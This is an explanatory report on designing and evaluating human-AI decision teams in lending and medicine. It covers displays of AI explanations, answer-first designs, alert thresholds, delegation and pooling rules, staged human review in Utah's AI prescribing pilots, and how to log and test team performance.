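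Suppose the AI recommends refusing a loan to a woman who has a steady income and repaid three earlier loans on time. Without seeing the AI's reason, the loan officer can't tell whether it is mistaken or has found a real problem in her file. If the screen shows that the main reason is how little she spends on online games, the officer can weigh this against her repayment record and see that it is a poor reason to refuse her.

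In Lu and Zhang's experiment, the AI treated gaming as an important sign of creditworthiness, which favoured men because they play more. Officers who saw the AI's reasons and the larger file reduced this gender gap. They also connected facts that the AI had not put together. According to Lu and Zhang, borderline applications were best left to the AI, while officers could correct its mistakes on applications that fitted no clear pattern.

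Lu and Zhang think that a large file and an explanation together make officers switch from quick, intuitive judgement to slow, deliberate thinking. Another possibility is that officers simply use the larger file to test a fact named in the explanation. This second reading would explain why the results differ so much from those of Bansal and colleagues, since highlighted words in a beer review only repeat part of what the reader can already see, and a one-sided argument for an answer gives the reader nothing to compare it with. It would also explain why explanations did not raise accuracy in Green and Chen's loan experiment, where each profile had only seven facts.

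The loan officers were also professionals who dealt with real applicants, so the file may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, a bank can use the idea at little cost. Its software can list the facts behind a recommendation, link each one to its place in the file so the officer can verify it, and show the strongest facts against the recommendation. The bank should then test the display on cases that the AI gets wrong, because an explanation that only persuades officers to agree with the AI will look good whenever the AI is right.

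### Asking for the person's answer first

A person who sees the AI's recommendation before looking at the case may never form an independent view. Green and Chen therefore had one group estimate each loan's risk, look at the AI's estimate and then answer again. The table shows how much of the gap between unaided people and the AI each group closed.

| Display | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|
| AI's estimate shown at once | 68% |
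| Own estimate first, then the AI's | 82% |
| AI's estimate shown at once, then the loan's outcome | 33% |

People made the best predictions when they gave their own estimate before seeing the AI's, and part of the benefit came from practice. Green and Chen scored each estimate from 0 to 1, with 1 for a perfect prediction. People who never saw the AI's estimates averaged 0.757. In the group that answered first, the initial estimates averaged 0.799, almost the same as the 0.802 of people who saw the AI's estimate at once. These initial estimates improved sharply after the first loan, perhaps because people had learned from the AI's estimate how high default risks usually are. The group's final estimates, made after seeing the AI's, averaged 0.813, compared with 0.823 for the AI alone.

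Telling participants after each loan whether it had been repaid did harm. Many reacted to these yes-or-no outcomes by giving extreme estimates, and estimates of 0% became 2.8 times as common after the first loan. But a borrower with a 20% risk of default will usually repay, so one repayment does not show that the risk was zero. Berger and colleagues may be right that people need feedback to learn when the AI errs, but a bank should probably give feedback on groups of loans, for example by telling an officer how many of the loans they rated at 20% defaulted.

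Pre-filling the form with the AI's estimate, as a lot of office software does, made no significant difference compared with showing the estimate beside the form.

The order also affected fairness. In the experiment on defendants, the AI did not use race, but participants could see each defendant's race. When the AI's estimate was higher than people's own, participants who saw it immediately moved halfway towards it for Black defendants and 12% of the way for white ones. Relative to the AI's estimates, their final estimates were also less favourable to Black defendants than to white ones, by 2.3 percentage points. This gap was 0.6 points among people who answered before seeing the AI's estimate. The loan data did not record race, so the experiment can't show whether the same happens in lending. A bank can find out by comparing how far its officers depart from the AI's estimates for different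 groups of applicants.

Other experiments give less support to answering first. Dreyfuss and Hoong varied the order from case to case and found no systematic effect on the loan specialists' decisions. But each specialist saw some cases in each order, so anything they learned from one order would have carried over to the other. In the diagnosis trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first did no better than those who began with the AI's analysis.

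The skin-cancer participants always answered before seeing the AI's answer, and many still gave up correct answers. When the AI agreed with their first answer, they changed it in only 6 of 375 cases, and their confidence rose by an average of 14 points. The added confidence is reasonable if the two judgements are independent, but a lesion that misleads the person may also mislead the AI.

Some designs, called cognitive forcing functions, make people think by delaying the AI's answer or slowing down their decision. Cao and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which these designs significantly reduced over-reliance on wrong recommendations. But Bansal and colleagues point out that a doctor who must work through every case before seeing the AI's answer may save no time by using it. They suggest showing the AI's reasons only when it disagrees with the person. A hospital could also ask doctors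 to answer first only when a mistake would be serious, to save them the extra effort on routine cases.

### Where to set the alert threshold

Much medical software shows nothing until its estimate passes a threshold and then raises an alert. When choosing this threshold, the hospital has to consider how much harm each kind of error does and, if the AI works with a doctor, which of the AI's errors the doctor will correct.

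Suppose a hospital can tune an AI in three ways, each producing 30 errors on 100 ill and 100 healthy patients. Its doctors recognise healthy images well, so they dismiss 80% of the false alarms but find only 20% of the diseases the AI misses. They accept all of the AI's correct answers.

| Tuning | AI's missed diseases | AI's false alarms | Team's missed diseases | Team's false alarms | Team's errors |
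|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few false alarms | 25 | 5 | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| Balanced | 15 | 15 | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Few missed diseases | 5 | 25 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

The three AIs are equally accurate alone, but the team makes less than half as many errors with the third as with the first. For doctors with the opposite strengths, the order would reverse.

Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, found a similar pattern among volunteers who look for blocked blood vessels in videos of mouse brains for an Alzheimer's research project. Each volunteer judged 150 cases, first alone and then with one of three simulated AIs, which were equally accurate but made different kinds of error. The volunteers were better at recognising vessels in which blood was flowing, so they did well with an AI that missed few blockages but raised more false alarms, which they could easily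 reject.

The effect also depended on the volunteers' skill. Novices improved but did not reach the AI's level, while the best volunteers could generally tell when to follow the AI and kept or improved their accuracy. Results varied most among volunteers about as accurate as the AI, and Inkpen and colleagues found this group particularly sensitive to how the AI was tuned. A hospital with both trainees and specialists may therefore need more than one threshold.

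The loan specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment had no information that could help them correct the AI, so the best alert threshold for them was the break-even point. A lower threshold makes sense when people can reliably dismiss the extra false alarms. The experienced mammography readers in Taib's experiment seemed able to do this, but inexperienced readers of brain scans could not.

To choose the right threshold, a hospital has to measure which of the AI's errors its doctors correct after seeing its answer, as well as the errors they make alone. In the skin-cancer experiment, participants recognised 79% of the cancers but fewer than half of the benign lesions before seeing the AI's answer. Judging by those results alone, they would seem to suit an AI that raises few false alarms and leaves them to find the cancers it misses. But when the AI wrongly called a cancer benign, the share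 of participants who recognised it fell from 86% to 46%.

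## Dividing cases between person and AI, or pooling their judgements

However good the display, the person still has to judge whether the AI's advice is right in each case. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) measured how well people do this in ten datasets, with more than 41,000 yes-or-no decisions about skin lesions, colonoscopies, fake videos, online reviews and other subjects.

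People and the AI disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases. The AI was right in 21 of these and the person in 13. People switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when they were right. They therefore resolved about 17.5 of the 34 disagreements correctly, hardly better than tossing a coin. Always following the AI would have resolved 21 correctly.

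Advice also takes time, because an expert who disagrees with a recommendation has to work out who is right. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, call this a reconciliation cost and warn that experts who face too much of it may start ignoring the AI.

An organisation can avoid this step by delegation, which means using a rule to send each case either to the AI alone or to a person. Alternatively, it can collect the judgements of people and AIs separately and combine them by a fixed procedure.

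### A rule for delegation

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, derive a delegation rule that needs only one measurement of human behaviour. Let *x* be the AI's calibrated probability that the answer is yes. An AI deciding alone says yes when *x* is above 50% and no when it is below, so it is right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). Let *V*(*x*) be the share of cases that people get right when they see *x*. The organisation should automate a case when

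max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*),

and otherwise give it to a person together with *x*.

Suppose a hospital has measured *V*(*x*) for its doctors and an AI that detects pneumonia, with these invented results for 1,000 patients:

| AI's probability | Patients | AI alone is right | Doctor who sees *x* is right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 95% | 90% | AI |
| 20% | 150 | 80% | 82% | Doctor |
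| 50% | 100 | 50% | 70% | Doctor |
| 80% | 150 | 80% | 84% | Doctor |
| 95% | 200 | 95% | 88% | AI |

The AI alone would be right for 860 patients, and doctors advised by the AI for 855. If the AI decides in the first and last rows and the doctors decide in the other three, together they are right for 889. The total rises because the doctors no longer decide for the 600 patients for whom they do worse than the AI, even though they are no better at using advice than before.

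If people used the AI's estimate perfectly, *V*(*x*) would never fall below the AI's accuracy, and the rule would automate nothing. Automation improves accuracy only because real people overrule good estimates. The hospital doesn't need to know whether they do so out of overconfidence, distrust or haste, because *V*(*x*) already includes the effect of all three.

The simple rule counts all errors equally. If a missed disease is again as bad as ten false alarms, Agarwal and colleagues' method still works, but the hospital has to compare the average harm from errors at each value of *x* instead of accuracy. Among 100 patients with an estimate of 5%, an AI that declares them all healthy misses five cases, which is as bad as 50 false alarms. If the doctors' ten errors are one missed case and nine false alarms, they are only as bad as 19 false alarms, so the doctors should keep these patients.

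### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested their rule on fact-checking (figures are from the August 2026 version of their paper). First, 1,501 online participants each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, which it made without internet access. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and giving accurate probabilities improved their chances in a lottery.

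People were right 62% of the time when the AI's probability was 50%, but they did worse than the AI alone when that probability was below 33% or above 69%. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025), Moehring said that people sometimes overruled the AI even when it gave a probability of 95%.

The researchers then calculated which arrangements should work best and tried them on 2,000 new participants. Each participant judged eight statements under each of five arrangements. The table also shows the AI's score when it worked alone.

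| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide without the AI | 68.9% |
| People decide and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide and see only a low, middle or high value | 72.5% |
| AI decides alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its probability for each statement | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

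Advice alone produced augmentation, but people still did worse than the AI. Delegation beat both the people and the AI. The difference between the last two rows is not statistically significant, so nearly all of the benefit came from choosing which statements to give to people, not from showing them the AI's probability. This makes sense because people received only the statements the AI was unsure about, and a probability near 50% is little help. People also spent less time without the probabilities, an average of 16 seconds per statement instead of 20, counting automated statements as zero.

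A statistical model that combined people's own probabilities with the AI's reached 75.3%, so a more elaborate arrangement could add little. Delegation scored 1.6 percentage points higher than the AI alone, a small improvement given that it involved people in almost half of the statements.

The participants mostly went wrong by trusting their own information too much. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this would raise the accuracy of advised people by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would add only 0.1. In the chest X-ray experiment, by contrast, radiologists trusted their own readings about the right amount but gave the AI too little weight. The researchers suggest that professionals know their own abilities better than amateurs do but distrust outside advice. A bank training its loan officers should therefore find out which mistake they make.

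The method can also predict how accurate people will be with untested displays, using the roughly correct assumption that their accuracy depends only on the probability they see. People without the AI were right more often than the first stage had predicted (68.9% against 67.3%), probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also easy for them. The other predictions were close. Radiologists and an AI that look at the same image probably find more of the same cases easy than these participants and GPT-4o did, so a hospital should measure *V*(*x*) with the display it intends to use.

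Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation, without new participants, for GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026. The model alone was right on 86.4% of the statements. The rule would still give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but this would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people made every decision with the model's advice, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

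### When people are unsure about the same cases

Delegating the AI's uncertain cases to people works only if people do better on them. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* with more than 420 online participants and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The questions covered expert knowledge, fact-checking, long texts and detecting deception. The AI was right on 68.9% of the questions, while the majority answer of three people was right on 49.9%.

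The researchers used the AI's and people's confidence to decide whose answer to accept. This raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy to about 78%. But the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor way to identify the questions people should answer.

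The researchers also looked at 191 questions on which the AI was especially unsure. On the 122 they kept for testing, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and people only 28.4%, so passing these questions to people would have lowered accuracy. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, they were right 38.3% of the time. This 0.6-point lead over the AI could easily be chance on so few questions. People improved mainly where the AI's suggestions included good advice, and did not improve significantly where the AI was wrong.

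When questions were broken into parts, the AI answered the parts it was sure of and left the others to people. On the uncertain questions, this raised accuracy by 25 points for long texts but not at all for detecting deception, perhaps because the parts covered what a conversation was about, not whether someone in it was lying.

The participants were not professionals, and many of the questions would be too hard for most specialists too. A radiologist can help more with an unclear X-ray than an online worker can with a graduate physics problem. But a hospital cannot infer from an AI's uncertainty that its doctors know better. It has to compare the doctors with the AI on the cases where the AI is uncertain, which is what *V*(*x*) does.

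### Learning to defer

The *V*(*x*) rule looks only at the AI's probability. Learning to defer uses other facts about the case too. A second model, the router, learns from past cases where the AI and the person each tend to go wrong. It then sends a case with features *z* to the AI when

P(AI wrong | *z*) < P(person wrong | *z*) + *c*,

where *c* is the cost of the person's time, measured in errors. Suppose that the AI misreads 6% of X-rays of a certain kind and radiologists misread 4%. If the hospital would accept three extra errors to save 100 readings, *c* is 3%, and the AI should read these X-rays.

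Researchers had mostly tested such routers with simulated experts. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, used real readings from the chest X-ray experiment. They also tried a router with a third option of sending the case to a radiologist along with the AI's reading.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
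| Radiologists with the AI | 92.3% |
| Router with two options (AI or radiologist) | 92.0% |
| Router with three options | 97.5% |

The usual two-option router was no better than the AI alone. The three-option router did far better and sent only 38% of cases to radiologists. It did so even when its only input was which abnormality was in question, so a hospital might get similar results from a simple list of who should handle each finding.

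This result needs confirmation before a hospital relies on it. The dataset has only 324 images, and Sun and colleagues had to combine the radiologists into one average reader because different radiologists had read different images. It is also hard to see why adding an option only 0.3 points better than the AI should produce a gain of more than five points. The three-option router also performed best on two larger datasets, but for those the researchers simulated both the AI's answers and the effect of its advice on radiologists.

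Where the law requires a person to make every decision, a router cannot assign cases to the AI alone, but the AI can still advise on only some of them. Wolczynski and colleagues designed a system that learns how often a particular expert accepts contradictory advice. It makes a recommendation only when it predicts that the expert will accept it and that the gain will outweigh the effort of reconciling it with the expert's own judgement. In tests with simulated experts, this improved decisions compared with similar systems that ignored how the expert responds. Simulations cannot establish whether real doctors will behave predictably enough for the system to work.

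### Separate roles and breast screening

Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol want radiology to move away from advice in general. According to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), they propose three ways of dividing the work:

- the AI goes first, for example by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the image;
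- the radiologist goes first, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up;
- the AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others, and the rest go to both.

A hospital could combine these arrangements. A trauma centre might have the AI read X-rays first overnight and have radiologists read them first when teaching trainees. Rajpurkar and Topol base their argument largely on the failure of AI advice, as in the chest X-ray experiment. That failure gives hospitals a reason to try something else, but it doesn't show that separate roles work better. Rajpurkar and Topol themselves call for pilot programmes.

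The best evidence so far comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to normal screening or screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

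| | Two radiologists | AI with one or two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. There were 82 with AI and 93 without, or 12% fewer with AI. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces them. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant.

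According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists also had 44% fewer readings. If only one radiologist had read each mammogram, the reduction would have been 50%, so about one mammogram in eight still had two readings. In the British reader experiment, radiologists found fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed. The MASAI results suggest that better detection of other cancers makes up for such losses in routine screening, at least with this AI.

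Because the trial compared two complete ways of working, it cannot separate the effect of the scores, which decided how many radiologists read each mammogram, from the effect of the marks, which showed them where to look. It also did not measure how the AI would have done alone, since a radiologist read every mammogram, so the result is not evidence of complementary team performance. But the evidence is strong that a screening programme can safely use fewer readings, which is mainly what a programme short of radiologists needs to know.

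### Staged review in Utah

Utah has gone further and lets an AI decide some cases without a doctor. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI prescribes acne treatments to adults, based on a questionnaire and photographs of the face. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the AI can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin and refers anyone who needs something else to a clinician.

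Human review decreases in three stages, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes:

| Stage | Human review |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every prescription afterwards, at least weekly |
| After that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral |

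To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious harm to patients and written approval from the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sets higher agreement thresholds for a pilot by the company Legion, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Agreement must exceed 98% on the first 250 requests and 99% on the next 1,000.

Staged review is a sensible way to introduce delegation, because the AI gets more freedom only after people have checked its work. But with only 100 patients in the first stage, an AI whose true rate of agreement was 92% would still have an 18% chance of reaching 95%. Automation bias may also raise agreement, because the physicians review prescriptions that the AI has already written. A stricter test would have them prescribe for some patients before seeing the AI's choice.

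An earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic has used an AI to renew prescriptions since January 2026, has progressed slowly. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the state had learned of no serious safety incidents. But a clinician still had to authorise every request, and the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

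Automating a decision also raises the question of who is responsible for an error, since no doctor made the decision. Utah assigns that responsibility to the company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring and operating its system. It also forbids the company to use its terms of service to exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output.

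Making the company liable leaves open who judges whether an AI's decisions are good enough. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that Utah's Medical Licensing Board considers itself best placed to assess whether Doctronic's renewals meet the standard of care. The state's AI office declined to suspend the Doctronic pilot and said the system was operating safely.

### Pooling the diagnoses of doctors and models

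Pooling keeps people involved in every case but doesn't ask them to judge the AI's advice. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study by Nikolas Zöller and colleagues, who used more than 40,000 diagnoses that medical professionals and five language models had made separately for over 2,100 written cases. The researchers converted the answers into standard medical terms, so that different names for the same disease counted as one answer. They then simulated groups of different sizes and kinds.

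Groups of models did better than 85% of the individual doctors. Mixed groups did better than groups of only doctors or only models, and those with several of each did best. Adding one model to a group of doctors, or one doctor to a group of models, clearly improved the results. Doctors often knew the answer when the models failed, because the two make different kinds of error.

The advantage was greatest for questions with many possible answers. Suppose two members of a group of five name the right disease and the other three each name a different wrong one. The right disease wins with two votes. If the question had been whether the patient has pneumonia, the three who were wrong would have given the same answer and outvoted the other two. Pooling should therefore help more with diagnosing a puzzling set of symptoms than with deciding whether to approve a loan.

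The study used written cases and looked only at diagnosis, so it does not show that patients would receive better treatment. It also simulated the groups from existing answers, whereas in a hospital somebody would have to pay several doctors to diagnose the same patient.

### A second person instead of advice

Berger and colleagues propose a cheaper form of pooling, the hybrid confirmation tree. One person and the AI judge a case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also has not seen the AI's advice, decides between their answers.

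The researchers simulated this method using answers people had given without AI help. It was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall. It also beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons, including one with expert dermatologists, where the gain was three points. It did worse in three, all about fake hotel reviews. People alone recognised these only 51% of the time, so the second person was close to guessing and could not reliably settle a disagreement.

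When the AI was right in a disagreement, the second person sided with it 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who received its advice and had to give up their own answer to follow it. But the second person also sided with the AI 53% of the time when it was wrong. Of the 34 disagreements per hundred cases, the second person settled about 21 correctly, compared with 17.5 for people who received advice.

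Always following the AI would also have settled 21 correctly. On average, the procedure raised the accuracy of advised people to the AI's level but not above it. The second person increased advised people's lead on datasets where they already did better than the AI, and narrowed the gap on datasets where they did worse.

In theory the procedure should do better than that. If each person is right with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and all three err independently, its accuracy is

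*pa* + *p*²(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*ap*.

The first term covers cases that the first person and the AI both get right. The other two cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly. This exceeds *a*, the accuracy of the AI alone, whenever

*a* < *p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²).

If doctors are right 80% of the time, the procedure would beat any AI that is less than 94% accurate. If they are right 70% of the time, that threshold falls to 84%. In the ten datasets, people were right about 69% of the time and the AI 77%, so the formula predicts an accuracy of nearly 81%. The actual accuracy was about 77%, because people and AIs tend to get the same cases wrong.

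The procedure's advantage over advice depends on how accurate the second person is. When Berger and colleagues simulated a highly accurate second person, the procedure beat advice by 17 points for the least accurate first readers and by almost 6 for the most accurate. With a weak second person, it did slightly worse than advice. A hospital should therefore let junior doctors read first and keep its best specialists for the disagreements.

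The main drawback is the extra work. The first person and the AI disagreed on 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so 100 cases would need 122 to 149 human readings. Giving one person the AI's advice on every case needs 100 readings, and delegation in the fact-checking experiment needed about 46. The second opinion would be a new expense for a bank with one loan officer per application, but a screening programme that already pays two radiologists to read every mammogram would save money because it would need fewer second readings.

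The procedure does make it easier to say who is responsible. A person reaches every final answer without seeing the AI's, so that person can explain it to a patient or an applicant. The AI still affects the outcome, because it determines which cases get a second look. If the first doctor and the AI make the same mistake, nobody else sees the case.

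## Testing a team before use and monitoring it afterwards

A bank or hospital that has chosen between advice, delegation and pooling still has to find out whether its choice works with its own staff and cases. It can't learn this from the AI's accuracy alone or from a study of another hospital's doctors. It needs to test the system with its staff before putting it into use, and to check regularly afterwards because the cases, the AI and the people all change.

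### Three ways of deciding the same cases

A sound test compares the person alone, the AI alone and the team on the same kind of cases, because a weak team can look good if either baseline is missing. A hospital can randomly assign each new scan to a radiologist who sees the AI's reading or to one who doesn't. The AI reads all the scans in the background, so testing it alone takes almost no extra work.

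The test should involve the people who will use the system, working under their normal workload. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice in the right cases. Twenty used lay people, and seven used a simulated AI. Such experiments are a poor guide to how an experienced radiologist will respond to a real system's advice.

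The share of ill patients in the test should be realistic too. Suppose an AI has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%. If half of the test patients are ill, 89% of its flags are correct, but this falls to 8% if only one in a hundred is ill, as may happen in screening. Doctors who learned to trust the flags in such a test would raise far too many false alarms in screening. The hospital should also decide before the test how many false alarms are as bad as one missed disease.

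*Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* (Su, 2025) describes a registered trial that makes this comparison for bank loans. The plan covers 200 loan officers and 5,000 applications. Half the officers work without AI, and the others get one of two versions of an assistant trained on the bank's past loans. The researchers record the officer's assessment, the AI's assessment and the final action, then compare approval rates and the performance of the approved loans. The trial is due to end in September 2027.

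### What to log

For each case, the log should contain the person's first judgement, the AI's output, the final decision and, once known, the outcome. The table shows an invented log for the 100 X-rays in the earlier example, where the doctor alone was right 80 times and the AI 88 times.

| First judgement | AI's answer | Final decision | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 74 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 8 |
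| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 6 |

The team is right 86 times. The simplest measures use only the last two judgements:

over-reliance rate = wrong final decisions when the AI is wrong / all cases where the AI is wrong = 8/12 = 67%,

under-reliance rate = wrong final decisions when the AI is right / all cases where the AI is right = 6/88 = 7%.

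In six of the eight cases where the doctor seemed to over-rely on the AI, she had made the same mistake before she saw its answer, so these figures are weak evidence that she trusts it far too much. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that take the first judgement into account. Relative AI reliance, the *a* in the earlier formula for the team's score, is how often she switches to the AI's correct answer after being wrong, here 8/14 or 57%. Relative self-reliance, the *b*, is how often she keeps her own correct answer when the AI is wrong, here 4/6 or 67%.

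The new measures show that the doctor abandoned two correct answers because of bad advice and missed six more by rejecting good advice. A hospital that had logged only the final decisions might have told her to trust the AI less, which would probably have made her results worse.

If the answers are numbers, the log can show how far the person moved towards the AI:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

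If a loan officer first estimates a 10% risk of default, sees the AI's estimate of 20% and settles on 13%, the officer has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.3. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, note that this measure describes how people use advice, and that it is harder to tell whether they were right to use it that way. The bank can find out only by comparing the estimates with repayments.

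Asking for a first judgement takes time and can change the decision, as it did in Green and Chen's loan experiment. If staff won't normally give one, the bank can ask for it in a random sample of cases. First judgements can't replace the person-alone group, because a doctor who knows that the AI will check her work may look less carefully. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may report high trust in an AI simply because it agrees with them, so a questionnaire about trust can't replace the log either.

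### How many decisions a test needs

Suppose the AI alone is right 88% of the time and a hospital wants to know whether its team reaches 90%. If the two are tested on separate cases, the number of decisions needed in each arm is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference by chance to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The result is 7.84 × 0.1956 / 0.0004, or about 3,800 decisions per arm. With 500 per arm, the hospital could reliably detect only a difference of about five points.

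Comparing the team and the AI on the same cases can save effort, because their results differ only where the doctors override the AI. If the doctors override it in 10% of cases and are right in 60% of those, the team is two percentage points more accurate than the AI, and about 2,000 cases are enough to detect the difference. Comparing the team with doctors working alone still requires separate groups of doctors or repeated readings of the same cases.

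The formula assumes independent decisions, but decisions by the same officer tend to be similar. If each officer makes *m* decisions and the correlation between them is *r*, the required number of decisions is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. Su's plan averages 25 applications per officer. If the correlation were 0.05, the factor would be 2.2, and the 5,000 applications would be equivalent to about 2,300 independent ones. A trial that size could miss a fall in the default rate from 12% to 10%, especially because only approved loans can default.

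A test also needs more decisions when some errors are worse than others. In the earlier example with weighted errors, doctors alone made 20 errors per hundred cases and the team made 14. Detecting that difference takes about 610 decisions per arm. If a missed disease counts as ten false alarms, detecting the difference in the weighted error total takes about 1,090 decisions per arm, because a few missed diseases account for much of that total.

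Rare diseases make testing even harder. In a programme that finds five cancers per 1,000 women, 3,800 mammograms would include only about 19 detectable cancers, far too few to compare how many each arm misses. A hospital can first measure missed cancers on a set of past scans that includes many cancers, then check false alarms and doctors' reactions to flags on scans with the normal rate of cancer.

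### Refused loans and lesions without a biopsy

All of these calculations need outcomes, but a bank has none for the applicants it refuses, and doctors generally don't biopsy a lesion that a radiologist considers harmless. These missing outcomes, known as the selective labels problem, can make overrides look better or worse than they are.

Suppose loan officers override the AI 200 times:

| Override | Number | Correct | Does the bank see the outcome? |
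|---|---|---|---|
| Officer grants a loan that the AI would refuse | 100 | 80 | Yes |
| Officer refuses a loan that the AI would grant | 100 | 10 | No |

The bank's records show that 80% of the overrides were correct, but the true figure is 45%. The records can also understate this share. If borrowers had repaid only 40 of the granted loans, and 80 of the refused applicants would have defaulted, the records would show 40% and the true figure would be 60%.

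For lesions, the bias depends on how the hospital counts cases without a biopsy. If it treats them all as benign, every radiologist who dismisses an AI's warning seems right until a cancer appears. If it counts only biopsied lesions, the overrides it includes are those in which the radiologist was more suspicious than the AI. Most of those lesions may turn out benign, even though the radiologist was right to check.

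A bank can find out how often the applicants it refuses would have defaulted by granting a random sample of the loans it would normally refuse. If 30% of these borrowers default, and a good loan earns €1,000 while a bad one costs €9,000, 50 such loans would lose about €100,000. The bank would still know the default rate only to within about 13 percentage points. It can reduce the loss by sampling applicants close to the threshold, but then it learns only about them. A hospital can't order random biopsies, but it can follow patients with later scans or ask independent specialists to reread the images.

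### What random assignment can recover

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to compare people's decisions with and without AI advice, even if nobody learns what the refused applicants would have done. The organisation randomly chooses the cases in which the person sees the AI's recommendation. For example, a bank could randomly divide 2,000 applicants into two groups of 1,000 and show its staff the AI's recommendations for only one group.

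| | Officers without AI | Officers with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans repaid | 540 | 570 | +30 |
| Loans in default | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| Good applicants refused | Unknown | Unknown | −30 |

Because assignment is random, both groups contain about the same number of applicants who would repay. If the officers with AI lend to 30 more of them, they must refuse 30 fewer. The AI's advice therefore prevented 40 errors per 1,000 applicants, although the bank doesn't know the total number of errors in either group.

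The general formula is

change in cost = change in defaults − *k* × change in repaid loans,

where *k* is the cost of refusing a good applicant, relative to a default. With losses of €1,000 and €9,000, *k* is 1/9. The change in cost is −10 − 30/9, or −13.3 defaults, which is worth €120,000.

The method can't measure the AI alone as exactly. If the AI would refuse a loan that an officer granted, the bank can see who was right. It can't see who was right if the AI would grant a loan that an officer refused. Suppose there are 70 such loans. If all 70 applicants would have repaid, the officers made 70 errors that the AI would have avoided. If all would have defaulted, the AI would have made 70 errors that the officers avoided. The difference between their error rates can therefore lie anywhere in a range of 14 percentage points. The range is narrow only if the officers seldom refuse loans that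 the AI would grant.

The method depends on two conditions. First, the AI's advice must affect repayment only through the decision to grant or refuse the loan. If officers also change the amount or the interest rate after seeing the advice, the same borrower might repay on one set of terms and default on another. Chen and colleagues faced this difficulty when they worked out the profit on the AI's terms in small-business lending. Second, advice on one application must not influence decisions on others, which is doubtful if officers learn from the AI.

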